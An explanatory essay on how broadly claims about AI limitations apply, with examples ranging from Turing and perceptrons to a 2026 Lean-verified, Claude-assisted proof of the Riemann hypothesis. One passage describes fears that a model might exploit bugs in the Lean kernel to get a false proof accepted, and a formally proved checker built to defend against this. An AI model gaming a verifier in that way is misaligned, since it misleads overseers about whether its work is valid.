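# What today's AI failures show about future AI: the scope of claims about AI limitations

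## What a claim about an AI limitation says

A limitation claim is a statement that an artificial intelligence (AI) system, or a class of systems, fails at a task or cannot do it. "Language models cannot count the objects in a picture" is a limitation claim, and so is "this chatbot got four of these ten sums wrong last Tuesday". Researchers, developers, journalists and officials make such claims, and others rely on these claims when deciding what work to give to AI and what to regulate.

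The two examples differ in scope, meaning the set of systems, tasks, conditions and dates a claim covers. The statement about the chatbot covers one product on one day. The statement about language models is a class-level claim, which covers every system of that kind, including those nobody has tested and, read literally, those nobody has built. People who agree about every test result can still disagree about scope.

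### The systems under discussion

A language model is a program that takes text and computes a score for each word or word fragment (a "token") that might come next. Other software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the program again. Repeating these steps many times produces an essay, an answer or code.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer is a neural network, a large set of simple units in connected layers, with an "attention" mechanism that gives more weight to the parts of the input that matter most at each point. Training sets the strengths of the connections. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), training begins with pretraining, in which the developer runs the network over billions or trillions of examples for weeks or months and adjusts the connections to reduce its errors. The developer then refines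 the model for particular uses in post-training, for instance by rewarding correct answers in mathematics.

A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through intermediate steps before it answers. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference this makes with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and stays dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answered "a sugar cube". A reasoning model listed a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared each with the clues, and answered "a coffee bean".

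Developers can also turn a model into an agent by connecting it to tools such as a web browser, a memory store or a program that runs code. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent by its ability to plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little or no human oversight, and gives creating files and delegating work to other agents as examples.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems. MMLU, for example, consists of multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic subjects. According to *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 86.4% in March 2023 and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 91.8% in December 2024, which left little room for later models to score higher. By mid-2026, developers mainly tested their frontier models, the most capable available at a given date,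 on long tasks for agents.

### Five parts of a limitation claim

A complete claim about an AI limitation specifies a system, a task, the test conditions, a date, and a force (how strongly the claim denies the ability). Everyday claims often omit several of these, so the reader has to guess them.

It can be hard to name the system that failed. GPT-5 is a model, whereas ChatGPT is a product that combines several models with a chat interface and web access, so a failure of ChatGPT may not be a failure of GPT-5. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, define the model narrowly as the core function from tokens to scores. They count everything else, even the rule for picking the next token, as part of the conditions. Product names can also hide which model handled a request. Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, notes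 that Anthropic could route some requests for its model Claude Fable 5 to another model, Opus 4.8.

A claim must specify the task just as carefully. Harding and Sharadin point out that an examiner testing whether a man can tell Ming vases from forgeries must choose some vases and decide what counts as a right answer. Either choice can go wrong. They cite a case in which GPT-4 seemed to get worse at a coding task between two updates, but only because the scoring rule mishandled a superficial change in how the model formatted its code.

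The conditions make up the configuration, which is everything around the model that affects a result, such as the exact version, the prompt, the reasoning setting, the tools and the limit on output length. The coffee-bean riddle shows how much one setting can change a result. Elicitation is testers' effort to find a configuration in which the model performs as well as it can.

Claims about AI limitations come in roughly four strengths. "Did not" reports an event. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats a single failed test item as only an observation, since the cause may be unstable output, ambiguous wording or a fault in the software that reads the answer. "Does not" requires a pattern of failure over many similar items. In *Large Language Models*, Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023) recommend running the same item several times and paraphrasing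 it, and add that even a clear failure on a cognitive test may only mean that the test was a poor way to bring out what the model had learned.

"Cannot by this method" is a much stronger claim, because it covers configurations that nobody has tried. The method may be narrow (this trained model, however one prompts it) or wide (any network that learns by predicting text). By Harding and Sharadin's exact standard for a single model, the model can do a task if there is at least one set of background conditions in which it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries". By "trying" they mean only that aiming at the task best explains the output. To test for this when a model answers 57 to 23 + 34, the tester changes 23 to 24 and checks that the answer changes, then rewords the original question and checks that the answer stays the same. A model that had been told to output 57 would fail the first check.

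A model is unable to do a task only if no set of conditions yields reliable success. One configuration that works reliably is therefore enough to prove the ability, but failures under many configurations leave open that another would have worked. Failed attempts are still some evidence of inability, and they are stronger evidence when the testers searched hard and in sensible places. Claims about a particular deployment are easier to support. Harding and Sharadin allow such claims, in which the tester holds fixed whatever the user cannot change. For example, it may be true that customers cannot get a product to do the task, and that may be all a buyer needs to know.

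The claim that AI systems "cannot in principle" do a task means no engineering could make them succeed. Tests alone never establish such a claim. It requires an argument from the nature of the systems, ideally a theorem.

Finally, a claim has two dates: when the system was tested and when the claim was made. Iacono distinguishes three ways a tested system can lag behind current ones: in days, in the number and size of the releases since, and in the tools, reasoning effort and other machinery around the model. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* reports that, on one series of independently run tests for agents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 49% in October 2024 and Claude Opus 5 scored 97% in July 2026. The claim that the best agents fail about half of these tasks was therefore fair in October 2024 but badly wrong by July 2026.

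### The ladder of scope

Iacono gives two wordings of a single result for GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model: "GPT-4o, queried in September 2024, achieved 68%" and "Large language models achieve 68%". Iacono doesn't specify the task, but it could be a set of exam questions. In that case, 32% of the answers were wrong, so both sentences can serve as limitation claims. The table orders these and other wordings by scope, from one model version to all machines.

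| Scope | Wording | Support needed |
|---|---|---|
| One dated version | GPT-4o, queried in September 2024, achieved 68% | A record of the exact version, configuration, questions and scoring |
| Its family | OpenAI's GPT models achieve 68% | The above, and a reason to think that the other GPT models share the cause of the errors |
| All transformers | Large language models achieve 68% | A reason to think that the cause lies in what transformers have in common, and not in one developer's data, model size or post-training |
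| All learned systems | No system that learns from examples will do much better than 68% | A reason to think that the cause lies in learning from examples as such |
| All machines | No machine will do much better than 68% | A reason to think that the cause lies in computation itself |

Even the dated sentence is slightly imprecise, because "GPT-4o" referred to more than one version over time. Iacono recommends the form "snapshot X, run on date Y, achieved Z under configuration C".

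The sentence about large language models has a different problem. It can mean several things, and one run of GPT-4o is not enough evidence for any of them. If it describes average performance, it needs evidence from a representative sample of models. If it describes the best that language models can do, it needs a test of the frontier models of the day. If it describes a limit on what language models will ever do, no set of scores is enough, and the speaker must explain why later models will not exceed it. Because the sentence is in the present tense, any of these readings also requires someone to repeat the test as new models appear or give a reason to expect the same score.

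A shared name is weak evidence that a limitation found in one version of a model has a cause common to the whole family. Iacono cites OpenAI's own scores of 33.2% for GPT-4o and 74.9% for GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs. The prompts and tools also differed, so the change of model may not account for the whole gain. Outsiders also have trouble checking how alike two models are. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) observes that developers' technical reports often omit the data recipe and the architecture for commercial reasons, and Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, argue that such restrictions threaten the conclusions researchers can draw.

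The differences are larger between model families. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns that findings about GPT-4 do not automatically hold for Meta's LLaMA or Anthropic's Claude, since differences in architecture and training can make systems that look alike behave differently. Researchers have no settled rules for predicting when a finding will transfer, meaning that it also holds for another system, usually a later one. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, treats this as a sampling problem. Each model has a particular architecture, starting values and training data, and nobody has said what a representative sample of models would be.

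Trott also ran an experiment on about the easiest case available, comparing four sizes of the small open Pythia models, each trained nine times on the same data from different random starting values. The experiment looked at a very simple component, an attention unit that points from each token to the one before it. These units emerged at about the same stage of training in all the models, after some 2 billion tokens, though earlier and more sharply in the larger ones. Their position in the network varied considerably more. So even among near-identical models, the finding about when the component emerges transferred well, but the finding about where it sits transferred less well. A claim about all transformers would have to hold across far more varied models than these.

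Counterexamples need no such help. A single transformer that does the task refutes the claim that transformers cannot, however many others have failed.

### Turing on induction from known machines

People made class-level claims about machines long before language models existed. In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) discussed a group of objections under the heading "Arguments from Various Disabilities". The objector grants that machines may do many things but insists that no one will ever make one that can do X, where X might be having a sense of humour, learning from experience, doing something really new or enjoying strawberries and cream.

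Turing remarked that objectors usually offered no support, and he suspected that most of them were generalising from experience. A person sees thousands of machines in a lifetime. They are ugly, each serves a very limited purpose, and each is useless for even a slightly different one, so the person concludes that these are "necessary properties of machines in general". In terms of the ladder, that reasoning goes from particular machines to all machines without any of the premises in between.

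Turing also explained why the inference was unsafe. Many of the limitations were associated with very small storage capacity, and until shortly before he wrote, very few machines could store even a thousand digits. The thousands of machines were therefore alike in having little storage, which was about to change, so looking at thousands more would not have helped. Turing compared the reasoning to that of English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

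This was a conjecture about why people held their views, and Turing offered no survey to back it. It removes one common reason for saying that a machine will never do X, but it doesn't show that one will. Ada Lovelace had remarked that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer designed in the nineteenth century, could not originate anything. Turing approved of the physicist Douglas Hartree's more careful formulation, which limited the point to "the machines constructed or projected at the time" and left open whether it applied to later machines.

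Generalizing from known cases is sound when they resemble the new cases in whatever produces the result. The philosopher Daniel Steel works this out for biology in *Across the Boundaries*, which Trott reviews with language models in mind in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*. For example, aflatoxins, a group of poisons, cause cancer in rats but did not appear to do so in mice. To decide which animal was the better guide to humans, researchers compared how each species breaks the poisons down. Mice detoxify them very effectively at a late stage of the process, and rats and humans do not, so the rat was the better model. The researchers had to compare the species only at the stage where a difference would change the outcome, so they did not need to know everything about humans.

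The same test applies to AI. If GPT-4o makes errors on the exam because it answers without intermediate steps, the result is a reasonable guide to how another model that answers this way will do, but a poor guide to how a reasoning model will do. If it makes errors because the questions are ambiguous, both of the other models may well make them too.

Forecasting is difficult because the new case does not exist yet. Steel calls a version of this problem the extrapolator's circle, in which we seem to need the knowledge we lack about the target to know that the sample is a good guide to it. Yet people often have to plan for successors, the later models that will replace or surpass the ones already studied. A law that takes three years to draft and bring into force will apply to models that nobody had trained when the drafting began. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers,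 who may entrench ineffective measures if they act early and leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. Bengio and colleagues also consider it plausible that progress to 2030 will slow, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically.

A planner who applies "language models achieve 68%" from a 2024 test to 2030 assumes that the cause of the errors will still be there, while one who expects every present failure to disappear assumes the opposite. Either could be right about a particular failure, but to find out they would have to ask what causes it and whether developers are likely to change that.

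## How critics and defenders specify the systems they mean

Many public arguments about what AI cannot do are about which systems the speaker meant. In an early argument about chess, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world champion within ten years. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus answered in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a report for the RAND Corporation, that no program could yet play even amateur chess, and that a ten-year-old novice had beaten the program Newell and Simon had helped to write.

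In 1967 Mac Hack, a chess program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, beat Dreyfus. AI researchers, including Seymour Papert of MIT, took the game as a refutation. Dreyfus replied that he had only been describing the programs of 1965. This works as a defence of that one statement, since a program from 1967 can't make a statement about 1965 false.

His critics had some reason to read him more broadly, though, because he also explained in the report why programs played badly. Dreyfus argued that a strong human player focuses on the promising part of the board, while a program has to go through the alternatives one by one, and their number grows exponentially with each move it looks ahead. That argument covers any program that plays by explicit search, whatever its date, so it is much broader than the remark about 1965. It failed in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue, which examined roughly 200 million positions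 a second, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Dreyfus may still have been right that people do not play chess this way. Simon and Newell had correctly predicted that a program would beat the world champion, but it happened thirty years later than they expected.

### What today's critics rule out

In an April 2026 lecture at Brown University, Yann LeCun, who won computing's Turing Award for his work on neural networks, also combined a report on current products with an argument about a method. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he said that almost no AI agents "at the moment" could predict the outcome of their own actions. That claim covers only agents at the time of the lecture, so a better agent the next year would not contradict it. His main claim was that language models are a dead end as a route to human-level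 intelligence, and that an industry that has staked hundreds of billions of dollars on them is mistaken.

LeCun's reason is that acting sensibly requires a world model. By this he means a system that takes the present state of the world and an imagined action, and predicts the state that would follow. A machine with a world model can compare several actions before it takes one. To build it, developers would have to train on video, audio and other noisy data that, in LeCun's view, the makers of language models tend to ignore. (He has argued separately that a language model's errors accumulate as it writes.)

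LeCun thinks human-level AI is possible. He expects that, at the very best, researchers might be convinced within five years that they are on a good path to it. His company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to develop world models, which gives him a financial interest in the argument but doesn't make it wrong.

In 2022 LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning had put the point more strongly, writing that a system "trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell quotes them in *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review. Their claim does not fit neatly on one rung of the ladder because it is about how systems are trained, not how they are designed. It covers any system trained only on text, even one with a quite different design, but not a transformer that learns from video. Successes in mathematics or coding do not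 settle whether LeCun and Browning were right, because they were talking about human intelligence as a whole.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has criticised successive generations of models. In *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* (2020), he listed sentences that OpenAI's GPT-2 had completed absurdly. When a sentence about dropping matches on kindling and logs in a fireplace ended with "you typically start a", the model continued with "ick". Later that year, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published a new list for GPT-3, which had written that a person died after drinking cranberry juice with a little grape juice in it. Both lists are sound as reports on the models tested. GPT-3 got some of the GPT-2 items right, so the first list did not reliably predict which mistakes the next model would make. But anyone who concluded from it only that the next model would also make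 absurd mistakes was correct.

Marcus (2023), in *“Math is hard” — if you are an LLM*, made a much broader claim. He was responding to a paper on MathGLM, a two-billion-parameter language model trained on 50 million step-by-step arithmetic records. It got about 85% of five-digit multiplications right, compared with about 5% for ChatGPT, but its accuracy fell steadily as the numbers grew longer. A pocket calculator would have scored 100% throughout. Marcus inferred that the model was generalising from similar examples and had never learned the procedure, and that more data would not change this. Language models "on their own remain stuck", he wrote, though "some kind of hybrid may well work". The hybrids he favours combine neural networks with symbolic systems, which apply explicit rules as a calculator does.

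The fall in accuracy as the numbers get longer does not by itself show that a model lacks a method for multiplying, because a model that has the right method but carries it out imperfectly shows the same decline. Suppose a model follows the school method but gets 1% of its single-digit multiplications wrong. Two five-digit numbers require 25 of these, so the model would get about 78% of such problems right even if it added perfectly. Two eight-digit numbers require 64, and it would get about 53% right. To tell whether a model has the method, a researcher has to look at its intermediate steps or inside the network.

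By February 2025 the target had changed somewhat. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) argued that "pure scaling" had failed. By this he meant the attempt to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with broadly human-level abilities) just by adding data and computing power. He accepted that giving models extra time to reason would help with some kinds of problem for a while. He expected the gains mainly in mathematics and coding, where developers can generate large amounts of verified training data, and doubted that they would carry over to the open-ended real world. The mathematical results of 2026 fit his forecast for mathematics well, but they do not test whether the gains carry over to the real world.

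In *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language* (September 2026), the sociologist of science Harry Collins distinguishes between kinds of research. He argues that human intelligence resides in groups. English belongs to a society of English speakers, and no single speaker controls how it changes. Scientists at a frontier also form a group. They have to agree on what to look for and what counts as a result, and they need new language for what they find, but a machine outside the group takes no part in this. His example is BACON, a 1980s program that supposedly rediscovered Kepler's laws of planetary motion. People had given it data that already fitted the laws, whereas Kepler had to separate the data from the noise.

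Collins concedes that in a "closed space", with fixed rules or clean data, computers can make discoveries that people have not made and even some that people cannot make. He counts mathematical problems and protein folding among these cases. When he asks whether anyone can build a machine that fully mimics human intelligence, he answers "Not yet". The magazine's introduction to his article contains a stronger claim, that AI "can never make a genuine scientific discovery" without involvement with practising scientists.

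The concession also makes his view hard to test. If a machine makes a discovery, a defender of Collins can always say that the field must have been closed. For a fair test, people would have to agree beforehand that a research question is open in his sense, then wait to see whether a machine answers it.

### What counts as a language model

GPT-3 was a network trained to predict text and little else. Developers have since added so much that ChatGPT and its competitors are, as Mitchell points out in The Yale Review, "not simply language models" but complex software systems. On Harding and Sharadin's narrow definition, a reasoning model is still a language model, because further training only changes the core function, while a calculator the model uses counts as part of the test conditions. Other people use "language model" for the whole product. The table lists four systems that people call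 by the same name.

| System | What it adds to the one above | A claim that its success would count against |
|---|---|---|
| A network trained only to predict text | | LeCun and Browning's, about systems trained on language alone |
| The same network after post-training | Human feedback, rewards for correct answers, practice in writing out steps | The claim by Marcus that language models on their own never learn to multiply |
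| A model with tools | A calculator, a web browser, a program that checks proofs | Claims about what AI products cannot do |
| A model with tools and an expert user | Choice of approach, ideas, corrections | Claims about what people cannot do with AI's help |

When a system succeeds at a task, that is evidence about the systems below it in the table, but not about those above it. If a model can multiply unaided, a product built around it should be able to multiply too. But if a product multiplies by calling a calculator, its success doesn't show whether the model can multiply alone.

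Defenders of AI often accuse critics of narrowing which systems their claims cover after a language model succeeds. Readers can check this accusation against what the critic wrote before the success. In October 2023, Marcus was already writing about "pure LLMs" and allowing that a hybrid might work. When he gave credit to a symbolic component in 2026, he was applying a distinction he had already published, so the accusation is wrong in his case.

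Marcus did not define "pure", but his own example limits what it can mean. He treated MathGLM as a pure language model even though it was trained on worked steps. To be consistent, he has to treat a reasoning model without tools the same way. If such a model reliably multiplies long numbers, that counts against the 2023 claim.

Marcus has also used the far broader label "deep learning", which covers nearly everything people do with large neural networks. He called a 2022 article "Deep learning is hitting a wall", although the passages he later quoted from it are about scaling. LeCun, then at Meta, joined in the public ridicule of the article. He has since rejected language models, which is consistent with his earlier position because they are only one kind of deep learning.

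### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

A result from November 2026 shows how hard it can be to say which system succeeded. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) explains it by imagining that each whole number x is prime with probability 1/ln(x), where ln is the natural logarithm. The hypothesis implies that the actual number of primes up to n never differs from the number this rule predicts by much more than the square root of n. For example, the rule predicts about 78,630 primes up to one million, and there are 78,498. The difference is about 130, while the square root of one million is 1,000.

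On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic who had worked with the company's model Claude, released a proof of this and of a more general version. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics so that a computer can check every step. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) notes that Alpöge used an internal model and that the proof exists only in Lean.

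By his own account, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge chose the direction. He had the idea of combining two quite different ideas that appeared together in a "toy setting", a simplified version of the problem, and then found the corresponding real setting. His timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November and starts with a result OpenAI announced on the first day, so another company's AI also contributed.

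Alpöge writes that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He says Claude astonished him tens of times, and he describes one of these occasions for mathematicians. The argument uses a chain of "theta lifts", which carry functions from one mathematical setting to another, and Claude suggested that for a sum of length X, the chain's length should be the square root of X. Claude must also have written nearly all of the code, since a person couldn't type 17 million lines in six weeks. Alpöge, whose employer sells Claude, is the only source for which ideas were his and which were Claude's.

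Mathlib is a library of mathematics that people have written in Lean over many years. It supplied the definitions and earlier theorems that the proof builds on, and already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had vetted. The vetted statement matters because an author who writes both the statement and the proof could, by accident or design, prove something easier. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers checked the work within a day. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement. Lean's kernel, the small component that has to approve every proof, accepted the proof, as did several checkers written by other programmers.

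Joachim Breitner's *Riemann con leche* (2026) explains why the extra checkers were worth having. In 2026 powerful AI models turned out to be very good at finding bugs in software, including the Lean kernel, and some people worried that a model might exploit such a bug to get a false proof accepted. Breitner had never seen a model try this unless someone asked it to. He had nonetheless just written a checker, con-leche, with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. The communities ran it and certified both the statement and the proof as correct.

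Lean was also the reason anyone believed the result. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version was over 250,000 pages long. In Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, an expert tells the journalist Konstantin Kakaes that Alpöge's short summary reads as if an insane person wrote it, and that only the Lean code made it worth taking seriously.

Commentators credited different systems with the same result. Romero's (2026) headline, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, credits AI alone, though his text mentions that Alpöge worked with Claude. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, puts the mathematician first. He calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but objects to how people had interpreted it. As far as he could tell, current AI could not have done it alone, because the work took months of guidance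 from an exceptional mathematician. It also relied heavily on Lean, which he describes as a symbolic AI system, and on Mathlib's two million lines. He doubts that the achievement will generalise, because medicine, business and robotics have nothing comparable, and he likens it to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov.

Marcus is right that the headline version gives the model too much credit, and Quanta's Kakaes agrees that this result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have required the expertise of the person guiding it. But Alpöge's help does not show that the model needed it. Testing that would require giving the same model the same problem without him. "Current AI could not have done it on its own" is a reasonable guess about one problem and one unreleased model in November 2026, but it is little basis for predicting what the next model can do.

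The role of Lean is also less clear than Marcus suggests. Researchers can use a proof checker to reward the model for valid proofs during training, to give it feedback on failed steps during the search, and to show others that the finished proof is valid. Only the last use is on public record here. Alpöge writes that he and Claude discovered a proof and "have also formalized the arguments", which sounds as if the discovery came first. If it did, a person and a language model found the proof and Lean confirmed it. If Lean guided the search throughout, the proof came from a hybrid system of the kind Marcus has long recommended.

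A simpler argument supports giving Claude a large share of the credit. Every mathematician already had access to Lean and Mathlib, and expert number theorists had worked on the Riemann hypothesis for generations. The new element in 2026 was the model. This rules out the view that the model was a minor assistant. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Kit Yates, 2026) goes further and concludes that AI "had overtaken humans" in mathematics, which the argument doesn't fully support because a human chose the approach.

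Marcus and his opponents disagree less about generality than they seem to. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of advanced AI, who expects the methods to extend to "anything you can definitely test", including work on improving AI itself. Marcus also links the success to verifiability, but they disagree about how much important work is easy to verify. Yudkowsky also argues that this result differs from earlier ones, which Marcus does not address. People could suspect that AI had previously solved only the famous problems that happened to suit it, but they had been naming the Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign for decades beforehand.

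Both critics and defenders can use the Deep Blue comparison. When OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster called it "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment" (De Toffoli and Duede 2026, *After Math*). Commentators at the time were comparing mathematics with games in which machines had already overtaken people. Marcus argues that Deep Blue's method was good for almost nothing else. But Anthropic sells Claude models for general use, while Deep Blue could only play chess. The comparison would be closer if Anthropic had built this model specially for mathematics.

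Before the checks had finished, Aaronson bet that the proof would stand. Lean was known to have bugs, but no AI result with a Lean certificate had so far needed a retraction, while several results without one had needed one. He expected that mathematicians would probably need years to work out the ideas for themselves. His title ironically uses "stochastic parrots", a dismissive name for language models that dates from 2021.

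That gap between a correct proof and one that people understand has led to a clear case of redefinition. The magazine's introduction to De Toffoli and Duede's *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* credits the two philosophers with a "radical new definition" of a proof as something that gives people insight, and says that no AI "proof" has yet done so. On that definition, AI has not proved the Riemann hypothesis. The value behind the definition is older, since the mathematician William Thurston argued in 1994 that the purpose of his profession was to advance human understanding. But someone who said in 2025 that AI would not prove the Riemann hypothesis would have meant that it would not produce a correct argument. A claim about AI's limitations should keep the meaning it had when the speaker made it, and this one turned out to be false.

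### Successes with missing details

Companies that claim success often leave the scope of their claims as unspecified as critics do. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of papers by an internal model on open mathematical problems. The next day Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, complained that the company had not described its procedure, the model's architecture, its training or how often it had failed. He wrote that the work might be a real step towards AGI or a clever use of Lean and artificial training data "with no generality whatsoever", and that nobody outside the company could tell which.

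Some of the missing information soon became available. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to the model and released results on 372 of them, or about 9%. According to the company, 63% of the 372 were full solutions and another 27% solved special cases. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of an ordinary ChatGPT Pro session, which rules out the huge teams of agents that OpenAI had used before. OpenAI provided complete Lean certificates for 42% of the results, but published the prompts and a short summary of the model's attempts for only ten.

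How much this secrecy matters depends on what one wants to conclude. A proof's correctness doesn't depend on how it was found, so the release refutes the claim that no AI system could solve such problems. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, defends the value of the results on similar grounds, but also wants mathematicians to hold the companies to account. An outsider does need the configuration to judge whether a customer could get similar results from a product on sale, or whether the method would work in chemistry.

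The same applies to the Riemann proof. "Claude" is the name of a family of models, and Alpöge used one that was not available to the public. Bylines add to the confusion because companies credit the work differently. Kakaes reports in Quanta Magazine that OpenAI signs its mathematical papers with the company's name, Anthropic lists Claude as the author, and Google DeepMind still names its researchers. A reader who relied on the bylines would conclude that people did the work at Google DeepMind and a machine did it at Anthropic.

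Mitchell also warns against inferring a general ability from a narrow success. With people, she writes, skill at one task often predicts skill at similar tasks. A student who can solve advanced problems can nearly always do the elementary ones. This prediction fails for AI because its abilities are "jagged". In one of her examples, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, though five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The size of the kiwis is irrelevant, so the answer is 190. Researchers at Apple found in 2025 that every model they tested did substantially worse when problems contained irrelevant details like this.

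She also explains how a system can succeed for the wrong reason. A network that classified skin lesions very accurately had learned, in part, to detect rulers, because doctors' photographs of malignant lesions more often included one. Its accuracy was real but would not have carried over to photographs without rulers.

Mitchell directs this warning at enthusiasts, but it applies equally to critics. If AI systems' skills are not grouped the way human skills are, then failing at an easy task is poor evidence that a model will fail at a harder one. A model that gets a word problem about kiwis wrong may still prove theorems. Anyone who uses success or failure on one task to predict performance on another has to say what the two tasks have in common for the model.

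### Gowers's dated account

The British mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) was unusually careful about the date in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*. He wrote on 12 August, shortly after OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems, and addressed readers in the "distant future (a month from now, say)". He expected that his post would soon be of interest mainly as a record of how things stood in early August 2026.

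Gowers thought language models were not yet better than all humans at every part of mathematics, because they work so much faster than people that there would otherwise have been a flood of results. He then examined the idea that they are especially good at finding counterexamples, which disprove a general statement by showing a case where it fails. Almost all of the most famous problems that language models had solved by then had been solved with counterexamples.

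Gowers was cautious about the idea, partly because it is hard to say what counts as a counterexample. The mathematician Ivan Vinogradov proved that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. Formally, one could say he found an example, a number N beyond which the statement holds for every odd number. But all the difficulty lay in reasoning about an arbitrary large odd number, and nobody would call the result a counterexample. Gowers also wanted an explanation of why language models would be suited to this kind of problem in particular, because without one the pattern might be an accident of the first few cases.

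Eight weeks later, in October, OpenAI released 372 results, of which Leech and colleagues counted only 78, or 21%, as counterexamples. This doesn't quite test the same pattern, since Gowers had been talking about the most famous problems and OpenAI's model had worked through a list of thousands. But in November, the most famous problem of all was settled by a proof. Gowers's description of early August is still accurate, but anyone who had turned it into a rule about language models would have had to withdraw the rule within about three months.

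## Theorems and arguments in principle

Gowers wanted an explanation before he would trust a pattern in a few months of results. A theorem provides one because its proof derives the failure from stated premises about how a system works. It can therefore cover systems that nobody has built yet, which no test can do. But the premises need checking, and people who repeat a theorem often leave them out.

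Several of the results below concern parity, the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. The answer is yes for 0111 and no for 0110.

### One layer and two

A perceptron is an early kind of neural network that makes yes-or-no decisions. *Perceptrons* (Minsky and Papert, 1969) defines it as a device that runs a set of small tests on its input, multiplies each result by a weight, adds them up and outputs yes if the total exceeds a threshold. Training changes only the weights and the threshold. In the simplest case, each test uses a single input value.

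A perceptron of this simplest kind can't compute parity even for two inputs, a function known as XOR ("exclusive or"). Call the weights w₁ and w₂ and the threshold t. The inputs 0 and 0 give a total of 0 and should produce a no, so t must be at least 0. A single 1 in either place should produce a yes, so w₁ and w₂ must each be greater than t. But then w₁ + w₂ is greater than 2t, which is at least t, so the perceptron also outputs yes for 1 and 1, which is wrong because two is even. Training can't fix this, because no choice of weights and threshold computes XOR.

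Adding a second layer solves the problem. Unit A outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and unit B outputs 1 if both are. Each is a simple perceptron with weights of 1 and a threshold of 0.5 for A and 1.5 for B. A final unit subtracts B's output from A's and outputs 1 if the result is more than 0.5.

| Inputs | A: at least one | B: both | A − B | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
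| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | no |

The same design works for n inputs. The first layer needs n units, for "at least one", "at least two" and so on, and the output unit alternately adds and subtracts their outputs.

Minsky and Papert proved much more than the XOR case. They showed that to compute the parity of n inputs, a perceptron needs at least one test that reads all n of them. They also proved that if each test sees only a small patch of a picture, no perceptron can tell whether a figure is in one piece. Their proof uses a long figure that is in two pieces. A change at either end would join them, but making both changes leaves two pieces. As with XOR, if each change alone pushes the perceptron's total over the threshold, both together push it further over, so the perceptron wrongly classifies the figure as being in one piece.

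These theorems are as true of a perceptron built today as they were in 1969. They assume that each test uses only part of the input and that there is only one layer of adjustable weights. Minsky and Papert also gave an opinion about networks with more layers, writing of "our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile". O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls this the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology. In the longer passage on the quotation site Quotewise, Minsky and Papert are more careful, calling it an important research problem to "elucidate (or reject)" the judgment and allowing that someone might discover "some powerful convergence theorem".

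Many readers treated the hunch as part of the proof. In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) recalls that people read the book as showing that neural networks were dead, when he and Minsky had demonstrated "something much less than this". He admits to some hostility behind the research but notes that more than half of the book is about what perceptrons can do. He thinks AI researchers read a verdict on whole kinds of machine into the book because they wanted one. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran attributes this official reading to the rise of symbolic AI, a rival approach that was then seeking legitimacy.

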